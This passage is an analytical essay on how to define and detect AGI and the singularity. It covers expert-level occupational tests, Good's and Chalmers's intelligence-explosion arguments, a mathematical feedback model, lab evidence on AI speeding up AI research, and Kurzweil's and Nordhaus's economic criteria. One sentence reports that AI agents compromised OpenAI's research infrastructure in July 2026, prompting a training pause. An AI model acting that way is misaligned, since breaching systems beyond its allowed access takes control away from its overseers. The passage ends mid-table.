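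The 2023 numbers are now mostly of historical interest as forecasts. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the surveyed researchers predicted in 2022 that AI would not be able to write simple Python code until around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

### A test that every human would fail

People are our only uncontroversial examples of general intelligence, so a definition that excludes all of them seems flawed. Critics of such definitions add that they mislead the public. "Human-level AI" sounds like a machine that can do what an ordinary person can, so people relax when experts say it is 25 years away. They don't realize that the experts mean a machine with the combined skills of a law firm, a hospital and a bank.

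The complaint about words comes from a disagreement about what generality is. On one view, which is close to Chollet's, it is the ability to learn. A good nurse who has never studied tax law is no less intelligent for that, and she could probably learn it with a few years of training. The panel's test measures existing expertise in 300 occupations, which a system could have acquired in training without being able to learn a 301st.

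Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gives the usual reply that beating randomly selected people isn't very interesting, because employers fill most jobs with people who have specialized in them. A hospital, for example, needs a radiologist, an accountant and a lawyer, none of whom could do the others' jobs. A machine that replaced the whole staff would need all three kinds of expertise, so the fair comparison is with the workforce as a whole rather than with any one worker.

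This reply correctly explains why the reference group should be skilled people, which is also why Morris and colleagues chose one, but it doesn't justify the rest of the panel's definition. Nine out of ten professionals are below the 90th percentile, and their employers keep them on. To replace a workforce, a machine would only have to be about as good as the typical worker, or slightly worse and much cheaper. It also wouldn't have to be a single system, since a hospital could buy its radiology and accounting software from different companies. And it wouldn't have to cover every occupation, because no employer has every occupation on its staff.

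The definition is too lenient in two respects. A system that does 90% of the tasks in an occupation leaves 10% for a person, who may be as indispensable as before. And a machine that costs five times as much as the staff will not replace them.

The reply therefore supports a test of competent work across most occupations at a competitive price, which is closer to OpenAI's charter than to the panel's definition. The objection instead supports a test of learning. One version would pick an occupation at random, give the system the training a new employee would get, and check whether it reaches the level of the typical employee. Most people could pass this test for many occupations, and a system that passed it for nearly all occupations would have a strong claim to general intelligence, regardless of what it knew at the start. Andrew Ng's proposed test has this form, but allows days of training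 instead of years.

### Is this AGI or superintelligence?

Some writers would call a system that passed the panel's test superintelligent. *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*, a running estimate by the commentator Alan D. Thompson, defines AGI as matching the median human and superintelligence as matching an expert in practically any field.

Most definitions of superintelligence require much more. METR reserves the word for AI that is more capable than every skilled human at intellectual tasks. Todd cites a scale from the *AI 2027* group with two stages above ordinary professional skill. An AI that matches the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks is "top-human-expert-dominating". It becomes superintelligent only when its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional. For example, if the median professional scored 50 and the best human 80, a superintelligence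 would need to score 140.

The panel's 90th-percentile threshold is lower than both stages. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers, so a machine exactly at that percentile would be a very good lawyer, but roughly 130,000 human lawyers would be at least as good. A machine at this level would be an Expert AGI on Google DeepMind's scale, two levels below superhuman.

In practice, though, a system that passed would almost certainly be far above the bar in most fields, because it can't pass until it reaches the bar in its weakest occupation, and its stronger fields keep improving in the meantime. In 2026, AI was already solving famous open problems in mathematics while still struggling with some office work. If the last occupation doesn't reach the 90th percentile until 2050, AI will have had decades to surpass every mathematician and programmer.

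A test that demands expertise in every occupation therefore sets the threshold at an advanced form of AGI, but a machine that passes it will probably already be superintelligent in many fields. Anyone who waits for a pass before preparing for superintelligence will have waited too long. The test is better suited to confirming that no important gaps remain.

### A study that could satisfy the test

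No one has run a study that could show whether a system meets the panel's definition. The 2025 and 2026 benchmarks of paid work cover at most a few dozen fields, and most of their tasks take hours or days. A convincing study would need an independent organizer, one unchanged version of a commercial system, and a list of occupations fixed before anyone saw the results.

A claim about every occupation needs more than a random sample of occupations, though a sample would be enough for most other purposes. Suppose the system falls short in three occupations out of 300. A random sample of 60 would miss all three about half the time. If only one occupation were weak, the organizers would have to test 285 to have a 95% chance of finding it. They should therefore give the system a short test in all 300, then a much longer one in those where it did poorly and in a random selection of the rest. Showing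 that a system fails takes much less testing, since the organizers can start with the occupations in which they expect it to do worst and stop at the first clear failure.

Estimating the 90th percentile of human performance requires testing many people. With 100 randomly chosen professionals in an occupation, the estimate could easily land between the 84th and the 96th percentile. Even that precision would require 30,000 people across 300 occupations. Paying each of them $60 an hour for a week's work would cost $72 million, which is a lot for a research project but little for the AI industry.

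If the study used few tasks per occupation, a good system would fail by chance. Suppose a system truly outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on 95% of the tasks in every occupation, when the requirement is 90%. With 20 tasks per occupation, it would fall short by chance in about one occupation in 13, so its chance of passing in all 300 would be practically zero. With 100 tasks per occupation, that chance would still be only 3%. If the organizers retested the system on 100 new tasks wherever it fell short, and counted a failure only if it fell short again, it would pass in all 300 about 96% of the time. However, with this retest, a system with a true rate of 85% in some occupation would pass in that occupation about one time in five.

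**Blind comparison.** Experienced members of each profession should grade the work without knowing whether a person or the machine produced it, as the graders for GDPval do. The organizers would have to put all documents into the same format, because graders may recognize a model by its headings and phrasing. For work with clients, they could use text or a neutral synthetic voice for both sides, though the human professionals would then lose some of the benefit of their personal manner. Graders also miss hidden defects, such as a flaw in a contract that can go unnoticed until the parties fall out, so some of the work should be graded months later, using its results.

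In each occupation a few of the tasks should last a month or more, such as closing a company's annual accounts, teaching a course or preparing a lawsuit. The system and several professionals would work on separate copies of the same project, with the same manager, the same changes of plan and the same right to ask questions. The organizers should report the results of these projects separately. Otherwise a system could fail all of them and still pass, because they would make up less than 10% of the tasks.

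**Cost accounting.** The definition counts only the cost of running the model, and the organizers should include failed attempts in it. They should also publish a full cost that adds software, supervision and repairs. Suppose a machine needs three attempts to write the $1,000 report from the earlier example, each using $300 of computing, and an expert spends four hours checking the work. The running cost is $900, well within the $5,000 limit. Checking raises the full cost to $1,300, so an employer who doesn't need a better report would save money by giving the job to a person.

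The most urgent part of such a study is recording how people performed in 2025. Professionals already do much of their work with AI, and by the 2040s few may remember how to do it with the tools of 2025. Organizers could now collect projects finished that year, along with the hours each took, and keep them private until a system is ready for the comparison.

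## The singularity as self-improving machine intelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that beat the 90th-percentile professional in every desk job would still fall short of this definition. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to start an "intelligence explosion", a feedback process in which AI improves AI at a growing rate. Many people use "the singularity" to mean this process.

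### Good's machine and what follows from it

Good's definition requires a machine to beat the best person at every intellectual activity by a wide margin. A machine that far surpassed every mathematician and lawyer but only equaled the best novelists would not meet it. Good left out physical skill and didn't specify how wide the margin must be.

Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person. It could design a better machine than people can, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the first machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

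The inference uses only one of the abilities in the definition, the ability to design machines. A system that was very good at designing AI but bad at diplomacy could start the process, so an intelligence explosion might begin well before any machine passes Good's test. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee an explosion, because each new machine might be only slightly better than the last and take longer to design.

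### Vinge's criterion

In 1993, Vinge defined the singularity by the creation of superhuman intelligence, which he said would lead to "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Rapid progress without superhuman intelligence would not meet this definition. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge thought the superhuman mind could be an AI, a computer network that "wakes up" together with its users, people closely linked to computers, or a biologically improved brain. A team of people and AI agents could therefore meet his criterion before any machine could alone. But he thought a person in 1993 with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test, so he evidently meant something more by superhuman intelligence, and he gave no test for it.

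Vinge listed signs that the singularity is approaching: automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, and radical ideas would become commonplace faster. These signs are weak evidence because ordinary technological progress would produce them too. Vinge expected the singularity to surprise even the researchers who caused it.

### Can anyone observe unpredictability?

People can judge whether the future has become unpredictable only by seeing earlier forecasts fail, and forecasts fail for many reasons. Forecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics in 2026, for example, but nearly all their errors were in the same direction, so they could correct for them by expecting faster progress. A better sign of Vinge's singularity would be large errors in both directions that persisted after forecasters had tried to correct them.

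One could test for this by asking a panel every year for forecasts one, two, five and ten years ahead, and checking how far ahead the panel still beats a simple rule, such as assuming that the current trend continues. If that distance shrank from ten years to one, the future would have become measurably harder to predict. The result would come late, though, since one must wait ten years to score a ten-year forecast.

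Predictability also depends on what is being predicted and who is predicting it. A weak chess player facing a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can safely predict who will win. Similarly, people might be unable to guess how a superintelligence would design a battery but still be confident that the battery would be better. The new machines might also be able to predict a future that people can't. Unpredictability therefore seems more useful for describing what a singularity would be like than for deciding whether one has occurred.

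### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's inference into a formal argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls a system "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
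2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each step holds only if there are no "defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of motivation, or deliberate prevention.

**There will be AI.** Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to copy what it does. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The main objection is that the brain may do something no machine can reproduce. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that human thought relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computation can imitate. Chalmers replies that people might then build a machine that uses those processes.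 Others object that a machine could behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence only by behavior, since a system that acts superintelligent will transform the world whether or not it is conscious. In 2010 he would have been surprised by human-level AI within thirty years. By late 2026, people mainly disagreed about whether this premise had already come true.

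**AI leads to AI+.** This premise depends on how people build the first AI. If they can easily improve the method, the next version will be more intelligent. Chalmers expects this of machine learning but not of brain emulation, because a more exact copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. An opponent could reply that human intelligence is at or near a limit, or that people can't build anything better than human-level machines. This objection has some appeal because today's models learn so much from human writing. But AI's proofs of famous open problems in 2026 make a general limit at the human level hard to believe, at least in mathematics.

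**AI+ leads to AI++.** This is Good's inference, and Chalmers considers it the most open to attack. It depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The main objection is diminishing returns. If a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

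The argument also assumes a scale on which to measure intelligence. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in a piece published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, complained that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's paper does define them, but he concedes that the argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. No one has a scale that measures intelligence from a mouse's to Einstein's and beyond.

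He solves this by replacing intelligence with two abilities. A system with more of the first, $G$, can build systems with still more of it. The second, $H$, is something people care about, such as skill at science. If $G$ explodes, $H$ explodes only to the extent that the two are correlated. This version fits systems with uneven abilities much better. Programming ability could grow explosively while skill at running a small shop barely changed, and whether that counted as a singularity would depend on how much breadth the word requires.

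### Three things people could be declaring

Someone who declares the singularity, as some people did after AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, could mean any of the following.

| Declaration | Evidence for it | How it could turn out to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A machine able to start an intelligence explosion exists | AI designs better AI with little human help | The gains shrink with each generation |
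| The explosion is under way | Improvements keep coming faster, because of AI's own research | The speed-up was a single jump, or came from more chips |
| The explosion has run its course | AI has leveled off far above human ability | The pause is temporary |

A machine able to start an intelligence explosion could exist without one happening, because its owners might decide not to use it that way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a very small example of such restraint. In July, after agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it intended to release.

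Vinge thought competition would make such restraint fail. OpenAI's figures suggest a more mundane problem, which is that restricting one class of models can shift computing power to others. When OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra in August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but increased use by other models made up for about 85% of the decline.

### A model of the feedback

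Let $A$ be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a lab's AI can do on a fixed number of chips. Let $R$ be all the research on AI software that anyone has ever done. Each doubling of $R$ produces $r$ doublings of $A$:

$$A = R^{\,r}$$

If AI does the research, and better software does proportionally more of it, then $R$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = cA = cR^{\,r}$$

where $c$ is a constant. For any $r$ other than 1, the solution is

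$$R^{\,1-r} = R_0^{\,1-r} + (1-r)\,c\,t$$

If $r$ is greater than 1, the right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at the time

$$t^* = \frac{R_0^{\,1-r}}{(r-1)\,c}$$

Since $1-r$ is negative, $R$ becomes infinite at that moment, and so does $A$. If $r$ is 1, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. If $r$ is less than 1, growth continues forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

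Dividing the growth of $A$ by $A$ itself gives a growth rate of $rcA^{1-1/r}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before. This factor is about 0.89 for $r = 1.2$ and 1.19 for $r = 0.8$. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones go as follows.

| $r$ | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 28.5 months | 148 months |
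| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | 38 months |

With $r = 1.2$, the model produces infinitely many doublings in about four and a half years. Physical limits would prevent this in any real system, and $r$ would presumably fall as the easier ideas ran out. With $r = 0.8$ there is no explosion, but software still becomes about a thousand times better in just over twelve years.

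Chalmers quotes a more extreme version from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles after two years, then after one, then after six months. Halving the time at every step requires an infinite $r$, which means no diminishing returns. Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete.

### Estimates of r, and the problem of experiments

The best-known estimates of $r$ come from fields where researchers could measure both research effort and the resulting gains in efficiency. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, put $r$ at about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for the chess engine Stockfish. In 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought adjusted such figures to fit modern AI and got a central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. That range covers everything from a marked slowdown to an explosion, so the estimates don't settle which to expect. They are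 also based on periods when people did nearly all the research.

The strongest argument against an explosion is that the model contains no experiments. AI researchers have to test their ideas, which takes chips, and software can't double the number of chips every few months. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple formula in which labor and computing power matter equally. Multiplying labor by four then only doubles the rate of research. With a fixed number of chips, the model becomes

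$$\frac{dR}{dt} = cA^{1/2}$$

and an explosion requires $r$ to be greater than 2. At $r = 1.2$, each doubling would take about 1.26 times as long as the last, so the same value of $r$ that produced an explosion now produces a slowdown.

The usual reply is that better software also makes experiments need less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. This helps if small experiments are enough, but not much if researchers have to test every idea at nearly the full size of the latest model, because those models keep growing.

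In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four leading AI labs to estimate how easily labor could replace computing power. They found that it could do so easily in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in the version that accounted for the growing size of leading models.

### How much AI research can AI do?

According to OpenAI's September report, agents in the company's research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work by mid-August. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

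OpenAI's November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration*, estimates that in October agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varies widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex work on inference code, which runs a finished model.

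These figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, presumably ones they thought an agent could do. Even if AI did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be at most 1.85 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90% of the work. The doubling of the success rate in seven months therefore matters more than the 46% itself.

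METR measures a model's ability on standard tasks by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The best model in March 2025 had a time horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in METR's first estimate in 2025.

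A steady doubling time could occur without any feedback, since companies also spend more on chips and staff every year. A doubling time that falls from seven months to 3.6 could be an early sign of an intelligence explosion, but a single improvement in training methods could also produce it.

Real research also seems to be harder than the test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from models' benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are not very reliable, because the estimates are extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements, but the gap is large enough to matter. If agents fail at short tasks in real labs, forecasts that rely on METR's trend probably place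 an intelligence explosion too early.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests more directly whether a model can choose good experiments, which would let a lab learn more from the same chips. The benchmark has eight open-ended research tasks. The model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent runs them so that programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. At least two of the 24 human experts attempted each task, and Sherburn compared the model with the best expert attempt.

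Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' scores with 2.3 times less computing power, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The confidence interval for the 2.3 figure runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be small. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

When Sherburn measured the same models by their final scores, however, performance doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. The two results are compatible because, once a score has nearly stopped rising, a slightly better researcher can reach the expert's final score in half the time and still finish with only a slightly higher score.

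The saving in computing power matters for the model above because it makes a fixed number of chips less of an obstacle. But the study gives the AI model its research question, and choosing the question may be the harder part of the research.

### Has AI research sped up?

An AI that can do research might still make little difference to progress if other work is the bottleneck, as it can be in coding. By Anthropic's count, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has examined what such a bottleneck would imply about this figure. If engineers used to spend half their time on work that AI can't speed up, and every piece of code needs that work, then even instant code could only double the useful output. An eightfold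 increase would mean that either AI had also sped up the other work or much of the extra code was worth little.

The best evidence on progress itself comes from a METR team that spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to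 AI.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But METR disclosed that there were redactions and which conclusions depended on them, so this is still much better evidence than a company's unsupported word.

Cotra, who also works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated how much more labor the doubling would require. Progress comes from both more chips and better software. If each normally contributes half and the growth in chips stays the same, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Under her formula, this would take nine times as much labor. Allowing for other assumptions and for ideas becoming harder to find, she estimates about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is consistent with her estimate, though people are poor judges of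 how much AI helps them.

She also points out that Anthropic has its own written criterion, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this criterion, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. The doubling criterion is unusually clear, but it doesn't measure whether progress keeps accelerating, so it could be met even if AI doubled the speed of research once and never increased it further.

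A good alternative explanation for Anthropic's speed-up is that the company reached an improvement OpenAI had already made. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen about 90% faster since April 2024. Coding agents were too weak then to be the cause, and Epoch links the change to reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that this earlier speed-up was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's came in late 2025, and each company sped up only once, by roughly a factor of two. METR accepts that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and its case that AI is the main cause now depends on the redacted evidence.

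A separate measure, pretraining loss, shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and is taken before reinforcement learning and the other later stages of training. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, tested on the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

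*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives an ordinary explanation for this apparent explosion on a graph. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved its problems, it benefited all at once from two years of human research and a stock of unused computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits this account. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though there was little test data.

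Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A lab could therefore have a feedback loop that hardly affected its loss, or its loss could fall sharply without one.

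AI is very probably already speeding up AI research. The evidence that this speed-up is self-reinforcing is much weaker, because all of these measures cover a year or less of faster progress, and several of the gains they show have other plausible causes.

### What a confirmed feedback loop would look like

After a single jump, progress continues at a new but steady pace, whereas a feedback loop with $r$ above 1 keeps speeding it up. Researchers need to watch several doublings to tell the two apart. With $r = 1.2$, the doubling time halves after six doublings. If the first doubling took six months, those six would take a little over two years, and noisy data would lengthen the wait. Epoch AI already runs a version of this check on four measures of ability, by fitting straight lines and hyperbolic curves to older data and testing which predicts later results better. Three of the four show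 acceleration, but reasoning models seem to be the cause.

Researchers would also have to subtract the effect of growth in chips and staff, since a lab that doubles its computing power every few months can accelerate without any help from AI. Evidence of a self-improvement loop would be most convincing if progress sped up in a year when a lab's supply of chips had stopped growing. The loop might appear in data on a lab's progress long before it affected economic growth, which some people use as their criterion instead.

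The cause is easier to establish by experiment. A lab could randomly assign its research teams either the newest model or the one from a year earlier, and give every team the same number of chips. After three months, outside experts would compare the results without knowing which team had which model. If the teams with the newest model made twice as much progress, AI would clearly be contributing. The lab would then repeat the experiment with each new model. In a feedback loop, better models would be better research assistants and so help produce still better models, so each model should help more than the last in absolute terms. If the benefit stopped growing while the models kept improving, experiments or human decisions would probably be the bottleneck.

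Such a trial would slow a company down, because half of its researchers would have to work with an outdated model while its competitors used their best ones. A regulator could remove that disadvantage by requiring every leading lab to run the same trial.

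## The singularity as a jump in economic growth or computing power

An intelligence explosion could be under way inside one company without changing life outside it. Two other criteria depend on changes in the wider world. Ray Kurzweil bases his on the total amount of machine intelligence, which he estimates from computing power. The economist William Nordhaus, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), looks for a jump in economic growth.

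### Kurzweil's billionfold increase

In a question-and-answer text for his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil writes that the singularity comes when technical progress is too fast for people without enhanced intelligence to follow. He sets the date at 2045 and expects the machine intelligence created that year to be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today", meaning in about 2005. The billionfold comparison is the part someone could check, because hardly anyone can follow all technical progress even now.

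AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the estimate behind it:

1. All human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second, or roughly 10¹⁶ each.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second, and the world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. Each year's new computers will then match all human brains together.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶, so the same spending will buy a billion times as much.

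Kurzweil doesn't count the second step as a singularity because he thinks the change would not yet be profound enough. AI Impacts finds this unclear, since adding computing power equal to that of all human brains every year could already be very disruptive. It suggests Kurzweil's figure of a billion makes more sense as an upper bound, a level by which something dramatic should have happened.

The date also requires computing to get cheaper much faster than it has. To get from the second step to the third in about 14 years, the price of computing has to halve every five or six months. Nordhaus's figures for 1940 to 2014 imply that it halved once a year at best. He also puts the capacity of a single brain at about 10¹⁸, a hundred times Kurzweil's estimate, so reaching the threshold would take almost seven more halvings.

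The publisher's description of Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps the date of 2045 but describes a different event. It says that by then people will be able to connect their brains to AI and enhance their intelligence "a millionfold". The million seems to describe what a connected person gains, while the billion compares a year's new machines with all of humanity, so the smaller number isn't necessarily a lower forecast. The two events could happen decades apart, because the world might have all the computers Kurzweil expects but no safe way to connect them to a brain.

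Computing power alone can't establish that either event has happened. Kurzweil calls hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and says the software of intelligence matters even more. In 2022 the fastest supercomputer passed 10¹⁸ operations per second, Nordhaus's figure for a brain, but scientists used it for ordinary simulations. Capacity can also understate what machines can do. The Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and cost around $30,000, so $1,000 bought about 0.3% of a brain by Kurzweil's estimate. Newer chips provide more computing power per dollar, though not hundreds of times more, and AI was proving famous theorems on them in 2026.

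### What cheap computing has to replace

Computing has become enormously cheaper since 1940, but the economy as a whole has not sped up. Nordhaus argues that this is because production also needs labor, energy and materials, and because people need goods, such as food, that computing can't replace. Cheap computing can cause explosive growth only if it can easily replace the other inputs to production.

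The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose computers become 10% cheaper relative to workers. If $\sigma$ is 1.25, firms use about 12.5% more computers per worker, so their spending on computers rises by about 2.5% relative to wages. If $\sigma$ is 0.75, they use only about 7.5% more, and their spending on computers falls by about 2.5% relative to wages. These small changes compound over many decades. If $\sigma$ is above 1, computers eventually account for nearly all spending, and their rapid improvement drives growth in the whole economy. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the share spent on computers shrinks toward zero, and slow-growing inputs such as labor limit economic growth however good computers get.

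Once machines do nearly all the work, output in Nordhaus's model grows at the rate

$$g = h + s\,\frac{Y_0}{K_0}\,e^{ht}$$

Here $h$ is the yearly improvement in the machines, $s$ is the share of output that people invest in more machines, $Y_0/K_0$ is the initial output per unit of machinery, and $t$ is the time in years. With $h$ at 10%, $s$ at 20% and $Y_0/K_0$ at 0.3, growth is 16% a year at first, 26% after ten years and 54% after twenty. The machines improve at a constant rate throughout, so an economic singularity can happen without AI improving AI, as long as machines can produce more machines without needing more workers.

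Nordhaus also simulated an economy that still depends on labor at the start. With $\sigma$ at 1.25 and machines improving by 10% a year, growth becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years. Workers' share of income approaches zero, but their wages are growing by 200% a year by year 80 because total income grows faster than their share shrinks.

Consumers could also speed up growth by spending more on fast-improving products. Nordhaus found, in US data on 89 kinds of consumption going back to 1929, that products with the fastest price declines took a slightly smaller share of spending over time, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even if people had shifted their spending toward these products, growth would only have approached that of the fastest-improving ones.

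### Nordhaus's six tests and the data of 2026

Nordhaus dates the singularity to when economic growth passes 20% a year. He looked for six signs of it in US data that mostly ended around 2014. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) still follows three of them.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | His verdict | Evidence by late 2026 |
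|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capital easily replaces labor ($\sigma$ above 1) | $\sigma$ close to 1, too uncertain to tell | Ambiguous | No reliable update |
| 2. Productivity growth speeds up | Peak in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative | No break from recent levels |
| 3. Capital's share of income rises | Up by about half a point a year since 2000 | Positive | Still rising |
| 4. Capital grows ever faster relative to output | A slow fall since 1960 | Negative | Stanford dropped this test |
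| 5. Information technology and software make up more of the capital stock | A rise, mainly in software and other intellectual property | Positive | Still rising |
| 6. Productivity speeds up outside the technology industry, revealing gains that statistics miss | No broad speed-up | Negative | No regular data |

He concluded that the singularity was not near, and he tentatively repeated this in the version he published in 2021. For the two positive tests, he extended the trends and got dates about a century away. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share of income passes 80%, which would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years, if the trend since 2000 continued.

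The third test can be updated with data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Labor's share of output in businesses outside farming was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, which leaves a non-labor share of 47.3%. At Nordhaus's pace of about half a percentage point a year, the non-labor share would take almost 70 years to reach 80%, so his projected date has hardly changed.

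The weakest part of Nordhaus's method is extending past trends in a straight line. In his simulation, nothing dramatic happens for decades before growth takes off, so steady growth in the past is poor evidence that growth will stay steady. A rising capital share is also weak evidence of an approaching singularity, because Nordhaus warns that housing and measurement errors may account for much of the rise.

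Stanford dropped the fourth test because its direction is unclear. Companies might build up machinery long before it raises output, but once the machines are productive enough, output would grow faster than the stock of machinery. Stanford dropped the first test because good estimates of $\sigma$ are hard to keep up to date, though employment data offer a hint. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) finds that since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. The declines are concentrated where people hand whole tasks to AI rather than work alongside it, as one would expect if AI were replacing labor. Across workers of all ages, however, employment in the most exposed occupations has grown by 1.1% a year.

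Stanford measures the three signs it kept with five indicators and added seven others, including interest rates and energy use. In July 2026 it rated the evidence for an economic transformation as strong on two of the twelve, mild on four and neutral on six, and found "no decisive evidence" overall. The two strong ratings were for capital's share of income and for software and research as a share of business assets. They are weaker evidence than the label suggests, because Stanford compares recent values with what chance would produce if the trend had gone flat in 2010. A series can therefore get a strong rating by continuing to rise at its old pace, as both of these did.

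One of the neutral indicators seems more telling. It measures the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to machines and other capital rather than workers, across the whole supply chain. If machines could build machines without people, that share would be 100 percent. It has been flat or slightly falling.

### Growth of 30% a year

Research on explosive growth often uses a higher threshold than Nordhaus's, with world output growing by 30% a year. Tom Davidson used it in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. It is about ten times the growth of recent decades. At a yearly growth rate $g$, output doubles in

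$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years.

| Yearly growth | Time to double | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
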